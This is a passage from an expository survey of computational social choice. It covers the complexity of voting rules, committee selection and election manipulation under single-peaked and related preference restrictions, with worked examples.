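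The Young rule, like Kemeny's, elects all the weak Condorcet winners here, because they need no deletions. The Dodgson rule requires an option to beat every other outright, so an option that ties with another needs swaps to win. In the two-voter example, b needs one swap, which turns cba into bca, while c needs two, because it has to pass both a and b on the first ballot. The Dodgson rule therefore elects only b, although c is also a weak Condorcet winner.

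Brandt and colleagues used this example to show that the Dodgson rule needs its own algorithm. They proved that every Dodgson winner is a weak Condorcet winner, and that a weak winner's ties can be broken with the fewest swaps by changing at most two ballots. The weak winner moves above the tied rivals to its left on one ballot and above those to its right on the other. The algorithm tries every suitable pair of ballots for every weak winner, which takes polynomial time. The proof is harder than the algorithm because a swap can produce a ballot that no longer fits the axis. For example, raising a to the top of cba gives acb, which has a valley at b.

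### Scores for the options that lose

A committee that wants to know how close the other options came to winning needs their scores as well as the winner. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2018), in *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner*, found that scores can be hard to compute even when the winner is easy to find. This happens under the Young rule when each voter either approves or disapproves of each option. The most approved option then beats or ties with every other, so it wins.

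Yet a loser's Young score can encode the NP-hard problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two joined by a line. Let each line of the network be an option, and each point a voter who approves the lines that touch it. Add an option x and one voter who approves only x. Then x beats or ties with every line only if the remaining voters include at most one end of each line. Deleting as few voters as possible therefore leaves x's supporter and a largest set of unconnected points.

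Single-peaked rankings cause no such trouble. The difficulty with Dodgson scores, which was open until Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra solved it, was again that swaps can take ballots off the axis. Let $N(y,x)$ be the number of voters who prefer y to x, and let $h$ be the largest number that can do so while x still beats y, which is $(n-1)/2$ for odd $n$ and $n/2-1$ for even $n$. On a single-peaked profile, the Dodgson score of x is

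$$\sum_{y \neq x} \max\bigl(0,\; N(y,x) - h\bigr).$$

For the ballots abcd, bcda and cbad, $h$ is 1, and the scores are 0 for b, 1 for c, 2 for a and 5 for d.

The score of an option x is never below this sum, because each swap gains x one vote against one rival. With arbitrary ballots the score may be higher, since x sometimes has to pass rivals it already beats to reach the one it needs to pass. Single-peaked ballots avoid these extra swaps. A single-peaked ballot cannot rank x below options on both sides of it, so all the options that a voter prefers to x lie on the same side, and the two sides can be treated separately.

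The options to the left of x that a voter prefers to x form a stretch of the axis ending right next to x, and the right side is symmetric. Let y be the leftmost rival that too many voters prefer to x. The method raises x to the top of every ballot whose stretch begins between y and x, and of just enough of the ballots whose stretch begins at y. For y and each rival between y and x, exactly $h$ voters then prefer that rival to x, and every swap was needed.

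Waste reappears under another common restriction, single-crossing preferences, where the voters, rather than the options, can be arranged in a line so that the preference between any two options changes at most once along it. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give an example with two ballots abxc and two acxb. Option x needs three more votes against a, one against b and one against c, for a total of five. But on every ballot x must pass b or c before it can pass a, so each vote gained against a takes two swaps, and its Dodgson score is six. They left open whether Dodgson scores are easy to compute for single-crossing ballots.

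Young scores need a different argument. Peters and Lackner (2017), in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle*, observe that if one voter prefers to x every alternative that another voter does, then deleting the first voter helps x at least as much as deleting the second. When preferences are single-peaked, the alternatives a voter prefers to x form a stretch of the axis next to x, on its left or its right. The stretches on each side are nested, so it is always best to delete the voters with the longest ones. The algorithm only has to try every combination of a number of deletions on the left and a number on the right.

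### Trees and circles

Some of these results carry over to profiles of small single-peaked width, which become single-peaked when small blocks of options are each treated as one option. Majorities order the blocks without cycles, at least when the number of voters is odd, and a program can find the order within each block by trying every possible one.

Replacing the line with a tree is a larger change. Suppose the options are villages on a branching road network without loops, and each voter likes villages less and less along every path away from a favourite. *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree* (Peters and colleagues, 2020) studies such preferences. As on a line, there is always a weak Condorcet winner, so Kemeny and Young winners remain easy to find.

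Kemeny rankings, however, are NP-hard to compute on trees. Adding a new option that everyone ranks first makes any profile single-peaked on a star, a tree with the new option in the centre and a separate branch to each of the others. The star doesn't restrict how voters order the other options, because each is one step from the centre. A Kemeny ranking of the new profile is the added option followed by a Kemeny ranking of the old profile, so a fast method for trees would give a fast method for all profiles. The added option always wins in this construction, and only ranking the others is hard. Elkind and colleagues list as open whether Kemeny rankings become easy to compute on trees with few branches.

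If preferences are single-peaked on a circle instead of a line, there may be no Condorcet winner. The hours of the day form a circle, for example when colleagues choose a time for a daily call. A voter's ranking is single-peaked on a circle if the circle can be cut somewhere to give a line on which the ranking is single-peaked. The cut can differ between voters. The ballots abc, bca and cab are all single-peaked on the circle a, b, c, but a majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

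Peters and Lackner proved that ballots single-peaked on a circle can produce any pattern of majorities. On the circle a, b, c, d, the ballots bacd and dacb both put a above c and disagree about each of the other five pairs. Adding both ballots therefore increases a's lead over c by two votes and leaves every other margin unchanged. Similar pairs of ballots exist for any two options on any circle, so any set of majorities can be built this way. The Kemeny rule depends only on the majority margins, so computing a Kemeny ranking is as hard on circles as in general. Young scores remain easy to compute, because cutting the circle at x still leaves two nested families of voters.

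### Instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting is the single transferable vote used to choose one winner, with options eliminated round by round. The median voter theorem doesn't determine who wins under this rule. If two voters submit abc, one bac and two cba, b is the Condorcet winner, but b is eliminated first and a wins. The Coombs method instead eliminates the option with the most last places. If the ballots are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the Condorcet winner always survives under this method. Only the ends of the remaining axis can come last, and if the Condorcet winner is at one end, a majority of voters have their peak there and rank the other end last, so the other end is eliminated.

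With a fixed order for breaking ties, instant-runoff voting is easy to compute, but the order may decide the election. With the single-peaked ballots abc, abc, bca and cba, options b and c tie for elimination. If b is eliminated, a and c tie, and if c is eliminated, a and b tie, so each of the three can win. One way to treat all options equally is to declare every option a winner if it wins under some way of breaking the ties. Deciding whether an option wins in this sense is NP-complete for arbitrary ballots. Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, think this hardness should not matter in political elections with moderately few candidates, because an algorithm solves the problem in time proportional to $2^m nm^2$ for $m$ candidates and $n$ voters.

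It appears to be still unknown whether single-peaked ballots make this problem easy. Elkind and colleagues listed the question as open in 2022, as did Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*. In the closest recent result, De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) proved in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* that the number of bits voters must send in the worst case grows in proportion to $n(\log m)^2$ in general, but only $n \log m$ when ballots are single-peaked on a known axis. Single-peaked voters can send less because, after naming a favourite, they only have to say whether their next choice is to the left or the right when their current option is eliminated. This reduces the communication needed under a fixed tie-break, but it does not settle how hard it is to check every way of breaking the ties.

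## Electing a committee that represents the voters

Suppose six voters elect a committee of two from candidates a, b, c, d and e, and submit the ballots abcde, bacde, cdbea, decba, edcba and bcade, all single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, e. One simple method is to elect the two candidates with the highest individual scores. The Borda rule gives a candidate 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second place, and so on down to 0, so b and c get 15 points each, d gets 13, a 9 and e 8. But if b and c fill both seats, the fourth and fifth voters get no one they rank above third. Candidates near the middle of the axis do well individually, and a committee made up only of them leaves voters at the ends unrepresented.

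### The Chamberlin–Courant rule

In 1983 John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed scoring the committee as a whole. Each voter's representative is the committee member whom that voter ranks highest. The committee's score is the sum of the Borda points that voters give to their representatives, and the committee with the highest score wins. Here {b, c} scores 3 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 19, while {b, d} scores 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 21.

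Good representation can be defined in more than one way. *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann, 2014) repeats a question from the economists Jonathan Levin and Barry Nalebuff about where three representatives should be if voters are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Equal spacing puts them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but positions of about 0.16, 0.5 and 0.83 minimize the average distance from a voter to the nearest representative. The Chamberlin–Courant rule follows the second idea, but uses points instead of distances to measure how well a representative suits a voter.

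Trying every committee is impractical even in a medium-sized election, since there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 candidates out of 50. The problem is also NP-hard, which again follows from vertex cover, the task of touching every line of a network with as few points as possible. Each point becomes a candidate, and each line becomes a voter who ranks the line's two ends first and second. A committee of k candidates then includes at least one of each voter's top two exactly when the k points touch every line. Elkind and colleagues use this argument for a scoring system that gives a score of one to each of a voter's top two candidates and zero to the rest.

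With Borda points, the proof needs extra candidates, because a voter whose best committee member is their third choice loses only one point more than a voter whose best is their second choice. We can give each line two voters, who rank its ends first and second in opposite orders, and follow these with a long list of dummy candidates, different for each voter. A voter with neither a top-two candidate nor a personal dummy on the committee then loses more points than the total loss allowed. Dummies don't help either, because satisfying a line's two voters with dummies takes two seats, while electing one end of the line takes only one. Tyler Lu and Craig Boutilier proved the NP-hardness of the Borda version in 2011.

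### Building the committee from left to right

When ballots are single-peaked, Betzler and colleagues find the best committee by dynamic programming, which means tabulating the answers to smaller versions of the problem. Number the candidates $a_1, \dots, a_m$ from left to right, and let $s_i(x)$ be the points that voter i gives to x. The table entry $z(t,j)$ is the best score of any committee of j members whose rightmost member is $a_t$. For one member, this is just the candidate's Borda score. For larger committees,

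$$z(t,j)=\max_{j-1\le p<t}\Bigl\{z(p,j-1)+\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\,s_i(a_t)-s_i(a_p)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The formula tries every candidate $a_p$ who could be the rightmost member before $a_t$ joins. The sum is the gain from adding $a_t$, and it compares $a_t$ only with $a_p$. This is enough even for voters whose representative is further to the left. If a voter's representative is $a_q$, to the left of $a_p$, the voter prefers $a_q$ to $a_p$. If the voter also preferred $a_t$ to $a_p$, the ballot would have a valley at $a_p$, which single-peaked ballots don't have. So the voter ranks $a_t$ below $a_p$ and keeps $a_q$, and the formula correctly adds zero.

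The formula can fail with other ballots. A voter who ranks the candidates adcbe is represented by a on the committee {a, b}, and remains so when d joins. The formula should therefore add nothing for this voter, but it would add two points, the difference between the voter's scores for d and b.

In the six-voter election, b alone scores 15. Adding d gains one point from the third voter, three from the fourth and two from the fifth, for a total of 21.

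| Rightmost member | Score alone | Best score with one member to the left | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | none | none |
| b | 15 | 9 + 7 = 16 | {a, b} |
| c | 15 | 15 + 4 = 19 | {b, c} |
| d | 13 | 15 + 6 = 21 | {b, d} |
| e | 8 | 15 + 5 = 20 | {b, e} |

The best committee of two is therefore {b, d}. For a third seat, the program applies the same formula to the scores for pairs. The best score is then 22, only one point higher than with two seats. It can be reached by adding e to {b, d} or d to {b, c}, among other ways.

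The running time is proportional to nm² for n voters and m candidates. With 50 candidates and 10 seats, the program computes 1,225 gains and fills in fewer than 500 entries. The proof doesn't depend on Borda points, so the method works for any scores that never rise down a ballot, even if each voter has a different scale.

*Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) reduced the time needed to find an optimal committee to little more than the time needed to read the ballots. It treats a committee as a path along the axis that stops at each member, where each step has a weight that depends only on its two ends. Known algorithms very quickly find the path with the smallest total weight for a fixed number of steps if two overlapping steps never have a larger total weight than two nested steps with the same four ends. The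 paper proves that single-peaked ballots guarantee this condition.

Some elections whose ballots nearly fit an axis are manageable too. Sornat and colleagues consider elections that would be single-peaked without a few new politicians. With d newcomers, the program tries each of the 2^d possible sets of them on the committee and fills the remaining seats along the axis. The chosen newcomers only set a minimum for each voter's score, and raising low scores to a minimum creates no valley. Ten newcomers require 1,024 runs. Under a standard conjecture about logical satisfiability problems, no algorithm can replace the 2 in 2^d with a smaller number.

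Chen, Hatschka and Simola (2023), in *Efficient Algorithms for Monroe and CC Rules in Multi-Winner Elections*, gave an algorithm for elections that would be single-peaked without a few of the voters, rather than without a few of the candidates. Its running time also grows steeply only with the number of those voters. The problem is NP-hard again if all voters may have ballots with up to three peaks. With Borda scores, it remains hard for preferences that are single-peaked on trees in general, though not on trees with few leaves.

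### Looking after the worst-off voter

The rule above is utilitarian, because it adds up everyone's points. Betzler and colleagues also studied an egalitarian version, in which a committee's score is the lowest number of points that any voter gives to their representative. The vertex cover argument shows that this version is NP-hard in general, because finding the best committee would determine whether any committee includes one of every voter's top two candidates.

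When ballots are single-peaked, each voter's top b choices form an interval of the axis. Finding a committee of k candidates that gives every voter one of these choices therefore means choosing k points so that every interval contains at least one, a problem known as interval stabbing. The greedy method moves along the axis from left to right. Whenever it reaches the right end of an interval that contains no chosen point, it chooses that end.

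In the six-voter election, the top-two intervals are ab, ab, cd, de, de and bc. The first interval to end is ab, so the method chooses b, which also lies in bc. Of the intervals that don't contain b, cd ends first, so the method chooses d, which also lies in both copies of de. The committee {b, d} therefore gives every voter a first or second choice. No committee of two can give everyone a first choice, because the voters have five different first choices.

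The greedy method never uses more points than necessary. Any solution must have a point in the interval that ends first. Moving that point to the interval's right end leaves no interval unstabbed, because every other interval that contained the point ends there or later. The same reasoning then applies to the intervals that this point does not stab. The check takes time proportional to nm, and a program can repeat it for different values of b to find the smallest one that works.

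The two versions can give different results. With a single seat, b and c tie on total points, but the egalitarian version elects c because nobody ranks c below third, while the fourth and fifth voters rank b fourth.

### Monroe's rule

Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, some members may represent many more voters than others. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, ten voters fill six seats. Five voters rank a first, and b, c, d, e and f are each ranked first by one voter. The best committee consists of these six candidates, so half the voters share one member. Chamberlin and Courant suggested weighting each member's vote in the committee by the number of voters the member represents. The political scientist Burt Monroe insisted on one vote per member, and in 1995 proposed instead that each member represent the same number of voters, give or take one when the numbers don't divide evenly.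 Monroe's rule otherwise maximises the same total.

For the six ballots above, {b, d} also wins under Monroe's rule, because b already represents three voters and d the other three. The committee {a, b} better illustrates the difficulty. Without Monroe's condition, a represents only the first voter, and the committee scores 16. To balance the committee, two of b's voters must move to a. The last voter, with ballot bcade, would lose two points by moving, but the voters with ballots decba and edcba would lose only one each. Every balanced assignment that loses the fewest points therefore gives a, the leftmost candidate, at least one of the two voters whose favourites are furthest to the right.

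This undermines the dynamic program, which relied on a new member on the right attracting no voter whose representative is further left than the previous member. Under Monroe's rule, a voter's representative may not be the committee member they like best. Whether a transfer is worthwhile also depends on how many voters every member already has, so storing one number for each possible rightmost member is not enough.

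The egalitarian version of Monroe's rule is still tractable on single-peaked ballots. It becomes a stabbing problem in which each point can serve only a limited number of intervals, and Betzler and colleagues solve it in time proportional to n³m³k³. That is polynomial but far slower than the time proportional to nm needed without the equal-numbers condition. With 100 voters, 20 candidates and 5 seats, n³m³k³ is 10^12 and nm is 2,000. The same algorithm works for the utilitarian version if voters only approve or disapprove of each candidate.

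With more general scores, the utilitarian version is NP-hard even on single-peaked ballots. Betzler and colleagues start from the exact cover problem, in which one must choose from a list of three-element sets so that every element is in exactly one chosen set. Each element and each set becomes a candidate, and each element also gets four voters. One of the four accepts only the element's own candidate, so every element candidate has to win. Each element candidate can represent only two more of the element's voters, which leaves one voter per element without a representative. Set candidates fill the remaining seats and must represent these leftover voters, three each. The total is good enough only if each chosen set contains the three elements whose voters it represents, so the chosen sets form an exact cover.

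The proof lets voters give the same score to several candidates and use different scales, so it does not settle the case of Borda points. Betzler and colleagues left that case open, Elkind and colleagues listed it as an open problem in 2022, and Chen and colleagues still marked it with a question mark in their 2023 overview. Piotr Skowron and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates* (2013) that Monroe's rule with Borda points is NP-hard under a related restriction, single-crossing ballots, where the voters form the line. The Chamberlin–Courant rule is easy on those ballots.

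### Proportional Approval Voting

Both rules so far score a committee by one representative per voter, but many voters care how many members they like. The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed Proportional Approval Voting in 1895. It uses approval ballots, on which each voter names any number of acceptable candidates. A voter gives a committee 1 point for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The committee with the most points wins.

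Suppose six voters approve a, b and c, three voters approve d, e and f, and there are three seats. Electing the candidates with the most approvals gives all three seats to the larger group. Under Proportional Approval Voting, that committee scores 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11. A committee with two seats for the larger group and one for the smaller scores 6 × (1 + 1/2) + 3 = 12, and the reverse split scores 6 + 3 × (1 + 1/2) = 10.5. The winning committee therefore splits the seats 2:1, the same ratio as the sizes of the groups.

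Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2014), in *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, settled a long-open question by proving that finding the winning committee is NP-hard. The closest analogue of single-peakedness for approval ballots is the candidate-interval condition, under which the candidates can be ordered in a line so that each voter approves a consecutive block. Edith Elkind and Martin Lackner conjectured in 2015 that the problem stays NP-hard even on such ballots. One reason was that the usual dynamic programming along the line seems to fail, because the value of another approved member depends on how many a voter already has, which varies from voter to voter.

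Peters (2016), in *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity*, disproved the conjecture without using a table. The method starts from an integer linear program. Let $y_c$ be 1 if candidate c is elected and 0 otherwise, and let $x_{i,\ell}$ be 1 if voter i has at least $\ell$ approved members. The program is to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\frac{x_{i,\ell}}{\ell}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c y_c=k,\qquad \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} x_{i,\ell}\le\sum_{c\text{ approved by }i}y_c\ \text{ for every } i,$$

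where every variable is 0 or 1. Since 1 is worth more than 1/2 and 1/2 more than 1/3, an optimal solution fills in each voter's x-variables in the right order without being forced to.

Integer programs are NP-hard in general, but they become solvable in polynomial time if the variables may take any value between 0 and 1. The solution may then elect fractions of candidates. Suppose there are four candidates and two seats, and each of six voters approves a different pair of candidates. Electing half of each candidate gives every voter one approved member, which scores 6. No real committee scores more than 5.5, because every real committee leaves one voter without an approved member.

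On candidate-interval ballots, the linear program always has an optimal solution without fractions, because the matrix of coefficients in its constraints is totally unimodular. This means that every square block obtained by deleting rows and columns has determinant −1, 0 or 1. The solutions that satisfy the constraints form a region with flat sides, and some corner of this region is always optimal. A corner's coordinates come from solving a square system of equations, and the only division involved is by the system's determinant. Total unimodularity makes this determinant 1 or −1, so the coordinates are whole numbers if the constraints contain only whole numbers.

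A matrix of zeros and ones is totally unimodular if the ones in every row are consecutive. To see why this gives whole-number solutions, let $r_j$ be the number of members elected from the first j candidates on the axis. If a voter approves the third to the seventh candidates, the number of approved members is $r_7-r_2$. The limit on seats fixes $r_m-r_0$ at k, so every condition is about the difference between two totals. The rate at which a voter's points increase also changes only where such a difference passes a whole number. At a corner, enough of these differences are whole numbers to determine every total in turn from $r_0=0$, so all the totals are whole numbers.

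Peters's approach also avoids having to find the axis first, which can take enough work to cancel out the benefit of a special algorithm. A standard integer programming solver begins by solving a version of the program that allows fractions. If the ballots are candidate-interval, this first step gives a whole-number solution and the solver stops, without needing the axis. If they are not, the same program still gives the correct committee, but it may take much longer. Peters also gave a program of this kind for the Chamberlin–Courant rule.

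### When the voters form the line

Approval ballots are voter-interval if the voters can be put in a line so that each candidate's supporters are consecutive. This could happen if the voters live along a road and each candidate is popular in one stretch of it. Peters's argument for the previous case does not work here, because the ones are now consecutive in the columns instead of the rows. The limit on seats adds a row of ones, which puts an extra one in each column that need not be next to the others.

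The problem can arise with just three voters and four candidates. Suppose all three voters approve a, only the first approves b, only the second approves c, and only the third approves d. Together with the row for the seats, the approvals form a square matrix with determinant ±2. With two seats, electing half of each candidate is a fractional corner of the region. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) listed the complexity of the voter-interval case as an open problem.

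Two groups settled the question in 2026 by showing that the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* that the same linear program always has an optimal solution without fractions, even though some of its corners have them. In the example, choosing half of each candidate scores only 3, while choosing *a* and one other candidate scores 3.5.

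Their algorithm starts from any optimal solution and looks for a candidate whose supporters include all the supporters of another candidate. It moves as much as possible of the second candidate's fraction to the first, which never lowers the score. It then fixes the candidates who are fully elected or fully rejected. Among the candidates who still have fractions, no one's supporters include all of another's, and a voter-interval election with this property is also candidate-interval. Peters's method can therefore fill the remaining seats. In the example's half-and-half solution, this shift moves b's half to a, who is then fully elected. Candidates c and d keep a half each, and either can take the second seat.

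Manurangsi and Sornat (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences*, replace the limit on seats with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the committee's score for each member. Without the row of ones for the seats, the matrix is totally unimodular again, so the best committee at any given penalty is easy to compute. The algorithm then searches for a penalty at which the best committee has the right size. It may find only a committee that is too small and another that is too large. This can happen in the example, where the best committee of one is candidate a, with 3 points, and each further member adds half a point. At a penalty of 1/2, the best committees of every size from one to four therefore tie.

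Manurangsi and Sornat's main theorem deals with such gaps by showing that, on voter-interval ballots, any two committees of different sizes can be combined into one of any size in between, with a score on or above the straight line between their scores. Google's AI model Gemini supplied both the idea of using prices and a slightly simplified version of the theorem, which the two researchers then checked and extended.

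Both results cover every rule of Thiele's type, in which each further approved member adds no more than the one before. Avramidis and colleagues also extend theirs to elections in which voters and candidates are each represented by an interval on the same line, and a voter approves every candidate whose interval overlaps with their own. For example, a candidate might support a range of tax rates, and a voter might approve anyone whose range includes a rate the voter can tolerate. They proved that the problem becomes NP-hard again if a tree replaces the line.

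## Manipulating an election

In the problems covered so far, a fast algorithm is welcome because it lets a group work out the result of its own vote. But some people want to compute how to change the result. Voters may coordinate insincere ballots (manipulation), officials may add or remove voters or candidates (control), and outsiders may pay people to vote differently (bribery). Researchers would prefer these attacks to be hard to plan.

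The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under every reasonable voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by lying, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to find a lie that works. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed in 1989 that this might be so hard to compute that voters have little choice but to be honest, and they presented a voting rule that is NP-hard to manipulate. Bartholdi and Orlin soon proved that the single transferable vote is also NP-hard to manipulate, even for one voter. Walsh (2011) writes in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* that a subfield grew out of the 1989 proposal.

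The hardness proofs rely on elections with complicated sets of ballots. In *The Shield that Never Was* (2009), Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues argued that the proofs are therefore irrelevant to many electorates. They wrote that if ballots are single-peaked, the complexity shield against manipulation "never existed in the first place".

### The veto rule with three options

Under the veto rule, each voter votes against the option they rank last, and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose shareholders with different voting weights are choosing between p, q and r. A shareholder of weight 7 has vetoed p, and nobody has vetoed q or r. Four others, with weights 5, 4, 3 and 2, want p to win. They know how everyone else has voted, and a tie for first place counts as a win.

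Since p has 7 vetoes, it loses unless q and r each get at least 7. The coalition has exactly 14 to give, so it must split them evenly, which it can do because 5 + 2 = 4 + 3. With weights of 5, 5, 3 and 1, it would still have 14 vetoes, but no group of members would have a total weight of 7, so p would lose.

The same construction works for any list of whole numbers with total 2K. If p has K vetoes and the numbers are the coalition's weights, p can win exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so weighted veto manipulation is NP-hard even with only three options.

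Now suppose that there are at least three options and that all ballots must be single-peaked on a known axis. Only the options at the two ends of the axis can be ranked last. If a voter outside the coalition has vetoed p, then p is at an end and at least one rival is in the middle, where nobody can veto it, so p can't win however the coalition votes. If no outsider has vetoed p, the coalition can make p a winner by vetoing something else. The coalition therefore only has to check whether any outsider ranks p last, and the weights no longer matter.

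This argument works only if the coalition's ballots also fit the axis, a condition that Faliszewski and colleagues adopted from Walsh's earlier work. If coalition members could submit any ranking, they could veto the middle option and would again have to look for a 7–7 split. The condition makes sense if a strange ballot, such as one that ranks a moderate tax rate below both extremes, would expose the coalition, but it is harder to justify when ballots are secret.

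### Adding and removing voters and candidates

Faliszewski and colleagues also considered ten kinds of control, in which an official adds or deletes voters or candidates to make a particular candidate win or lose. Under plurality, the six kinds that change the list of candidates are NP-hard for arbitrary ballots. Under approval voting, where the option with the most approvals wins, the two NP-hard kinds are adding voters and deleting voters to make a particular candidate win. All eight can be solved in polynomial time when ballots are single-peaked.

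Under plurality, single-peaked preferences make it easy to work out which candidates to remove to help another win, because a candidate's first places depend only on the nearest remaining candidate on each side. Suppose candidates a, b, p, d and e stand on the axis in that order and have 2, 6, 4, 1 and 5 first places. An official who wants p to win may remove one of them. Removing e doesn't help p, because all five of its votes pass to d. Removing b sends its six votes to a or p, and if they split evenly, p wins with 7 votes to 5 each for a and e. With arbitrary ballots, either removal could send votes to any of the other candidates.

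In general, the official tries every combination of how many neighbours to remove on p's left and how many on its right. Each combination determines p's votes. The official must also remove any candidate who still has more votes than p, since removing others never reduces a remaining candidate's total. The official then checks whether the removals stay within the limit. With m candidates, there are at most about m² combinations.

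Adding voters under approval voting takes a more careful argument. Suppose a, b, p, c and d, in that order on the axis, have 4, 2, 3, 4 and 1 approvals, and the official may register one more voter to help p. One available voter approves a, b and p, and another approves only b and p. Adding either would raise p to 4 approvals, level with c, but adding the first would also raise a to 5. Adding the second would leave p tied for first with a and c.

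The method generalises this choice. To catch up with a rival on its right, p needs voters whose approved interval includes p but stops short of that rival. Among these, the official picks the voters whose intervals reach least far to the left, since an interval that reaches further left helps the same rivals on that side and possibly more. With arbitrary ballots, two voters may help entirely different rivals, so there may be no safer choice.

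Bribery can also become easy when ballots are single-peaked. Brandt and colleagues proved that the bribery problem can then be solved in polynomial time under the Kemeny rule and under Llull's rule, which counts the rivals that an option beats or ties with in pairwise votes. Under both rules, the problem is NP-hard in general.

### What stays hard

The effect of single-peaked ballots on manipulating the Borda rule depends on the number of options. With three options and weighted votes, manipulation is NP-hard in general but easy when ballots are single-peaked. Suppose a coalition wants option p to win. If p is in the middle of the axis, every ballot gives it 1 or 2 points and gives its two rivals at most 2 points between them. So p's total is at least the average of theirs, and at most one rival can be ahead. The coalition ranks p first and any rival that is ahead last. If p is at an end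 of the axis, only one single-peaked ballot ranks it first, so the coalition casts that ballot.

With four options, p can trail rivals on both sides, and the problem is NP-complete. Faliszewski and colleagues again prove this by reduction from the partition problem. For the same coalition weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, their construction uses the axis a, b, p, c and two outside voters, one of weight 77 with ballot cpba and one of weight 49 with ballot bapc. The coalition should always rank p first, and its only sensible ballots are then pbac and pcba.

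| Option | Before the coalition votes | All four submit pbac | All four submit pcba | Weight 7 submits each ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 98 | 112 | 98 | 105 |
| b | 224 | 252 | 238 | 245 |
| p | 203 | 245 | 245 | 245 |
| c | 231 | 231 | 259 | 245 |

Whichever rival the coalition puts second gains on p's other supporters. The coalition therefore has to balance the two rivals, and only an exact 7–7 split works.

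Having more options can also make manipulation easier. Suppose each voter votes against three options and supports the rest. When ballots are single-peaked and weighted, this rule is easy to manipulate with three or four options, NP-complete to manipulate with five, and easy again with six or more. With five options, each voter supports two neighbours on the axis, so anyone supporting p must also support the option on its left or the one on its right. The coalition may then have to divide its voting weight evenly between those two options. With seven or more options, each voter supports a block covering more than half the axis. Every block includes the middle option, so p can win only if every voter outside the coalition supports it.

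The single transferable vote also stays NP-hard to manipulate with three candidates and weighted votes. Walsh proved this with the same kind of election that makes it hard to tell who can still win. The late voters now act as a coalition, which can be of any size, and must split their weight evenly to eliminate the middle candidate. The problem is NP-hard whether the coalition wants a particular candidate to win or to lose.

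These proofs use weighted votes, but some problems stay hard without them. Yang proved in *On the Complexity of Borda Control in Single-Peaked Elections* that it is NP-hard to make a chosen candidate win under the Borda rule by adding or deleting voters, even when ballots are single-peaked. The same problems are easy when each voter instead has a least-liked point and prefers options further from it. Less is known about manipulation by voters with equal weights. For arbitrary ballots, Borda manipulation is NP-hard with only two manipulators. On single-peaked ballots it is easy for one or two, and Elkind and colleagues listed the case of three or more as open in 2022.

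### A rule on which the restriction backfires

Counting votes is no harder on single-peaked ballots than on arbitrary ones, because an algorithm that works on every profile also works on the single-peaked ones. Manipulation may be harder, though, because the coalition's own ballots must also be single-peaked, which may rule out the one insincere ballot that always works.

Faliszewski and colleagues built an artificial rule to show this. Voters submit approval ballots, and if there is no axis on which the options approved on each ballot form an interval, all the options win. If there is such an axis, the rule reads the name of the alphabetically first option as a coded logical formula. All the options then win if the formula can be made true and some voter approves of nothing. Otherwise they all lose.

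With arbitrary ballots and at least three options, a coalition of three always succeeds. One member approves a and b, another b and c, and the third a and c. No ordering of the options on a line makes all three pairs neighbours, so everyone wins. If the ballots must fit an axis, the coalition instead has to determine whether the formula can be made true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

The example proves only that restricting voters to single-peaked preferences can make manipulation harder in principle. The rule has the hard problem built into it, so computing the winner is hard even when nobody manipulates the election. Faliszewski and colleagues call the rule highly unnatural and conjecture that no existing, natural rule becomes harder to manipulate under the restriction.

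### A few stray voters

Real electorates rarely fit an axis perfectly, and one ballot that doesn't fit can be enough to make manipulation hard again. In the shareholders' election that opened this discussion, for example, the only ballot that doesn't fit the axis q, p, r is the one from the shareholder of weight 7 who vetoes p. The coalition can split its vetoes between q and r using single-peaked ballots.

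*The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) shows exactly how many voters can depart from the axis before weighted veto manipulation becomes hard. With m options and up to l voters whose ballots may depart from the axis, the problem takes polynomial time if l is at most m − 3 and is NP-complete if l is larger. The limit l covers both members of the manipulating coalition and other voters.

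Only stray voters can veto the m − 2 options between the two ends, and each can veto at most one. With fewer than m − 2 stray voters, some option finishes without a veto, so p can win only if no one outside the coalition has vetoed p. With m − 2 stray voters, each may have vetoed a different interior option with weight K. A coalition with total weight 2K then needs to give each end exactly K vetoes, which is the partition problem again. Two stray voters are therefore enough to make the problem hard with four options but not with five.

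The theorem is about coalitions with weighted votes. Elkind and colleagues write "unweighted" when they restate it, but this must be a mistake, because they also report that unweighted veto manipulation is easy for arbitrary ballots.

Under the veto rule, manipulating an election with ten options stays computationally easy with up to seven voters whose ballots are not single-peaked. Seven is a lot in a committee of twenty but very few in an electorate of thousands, so we can infer little about the worst case in a large election from the result for perfectly single-peaked ballots.

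The easiness of control under approval voting is more robust to stray voters. Control by adding or deleting voters remains computationally easy as long as the number of stray voters grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size. The algorithm tries every possible selection of the stray voters and, for each one, handles the other voters with the method for single-peaked ballots. With twenty stray voters, it runs that method about a million times.

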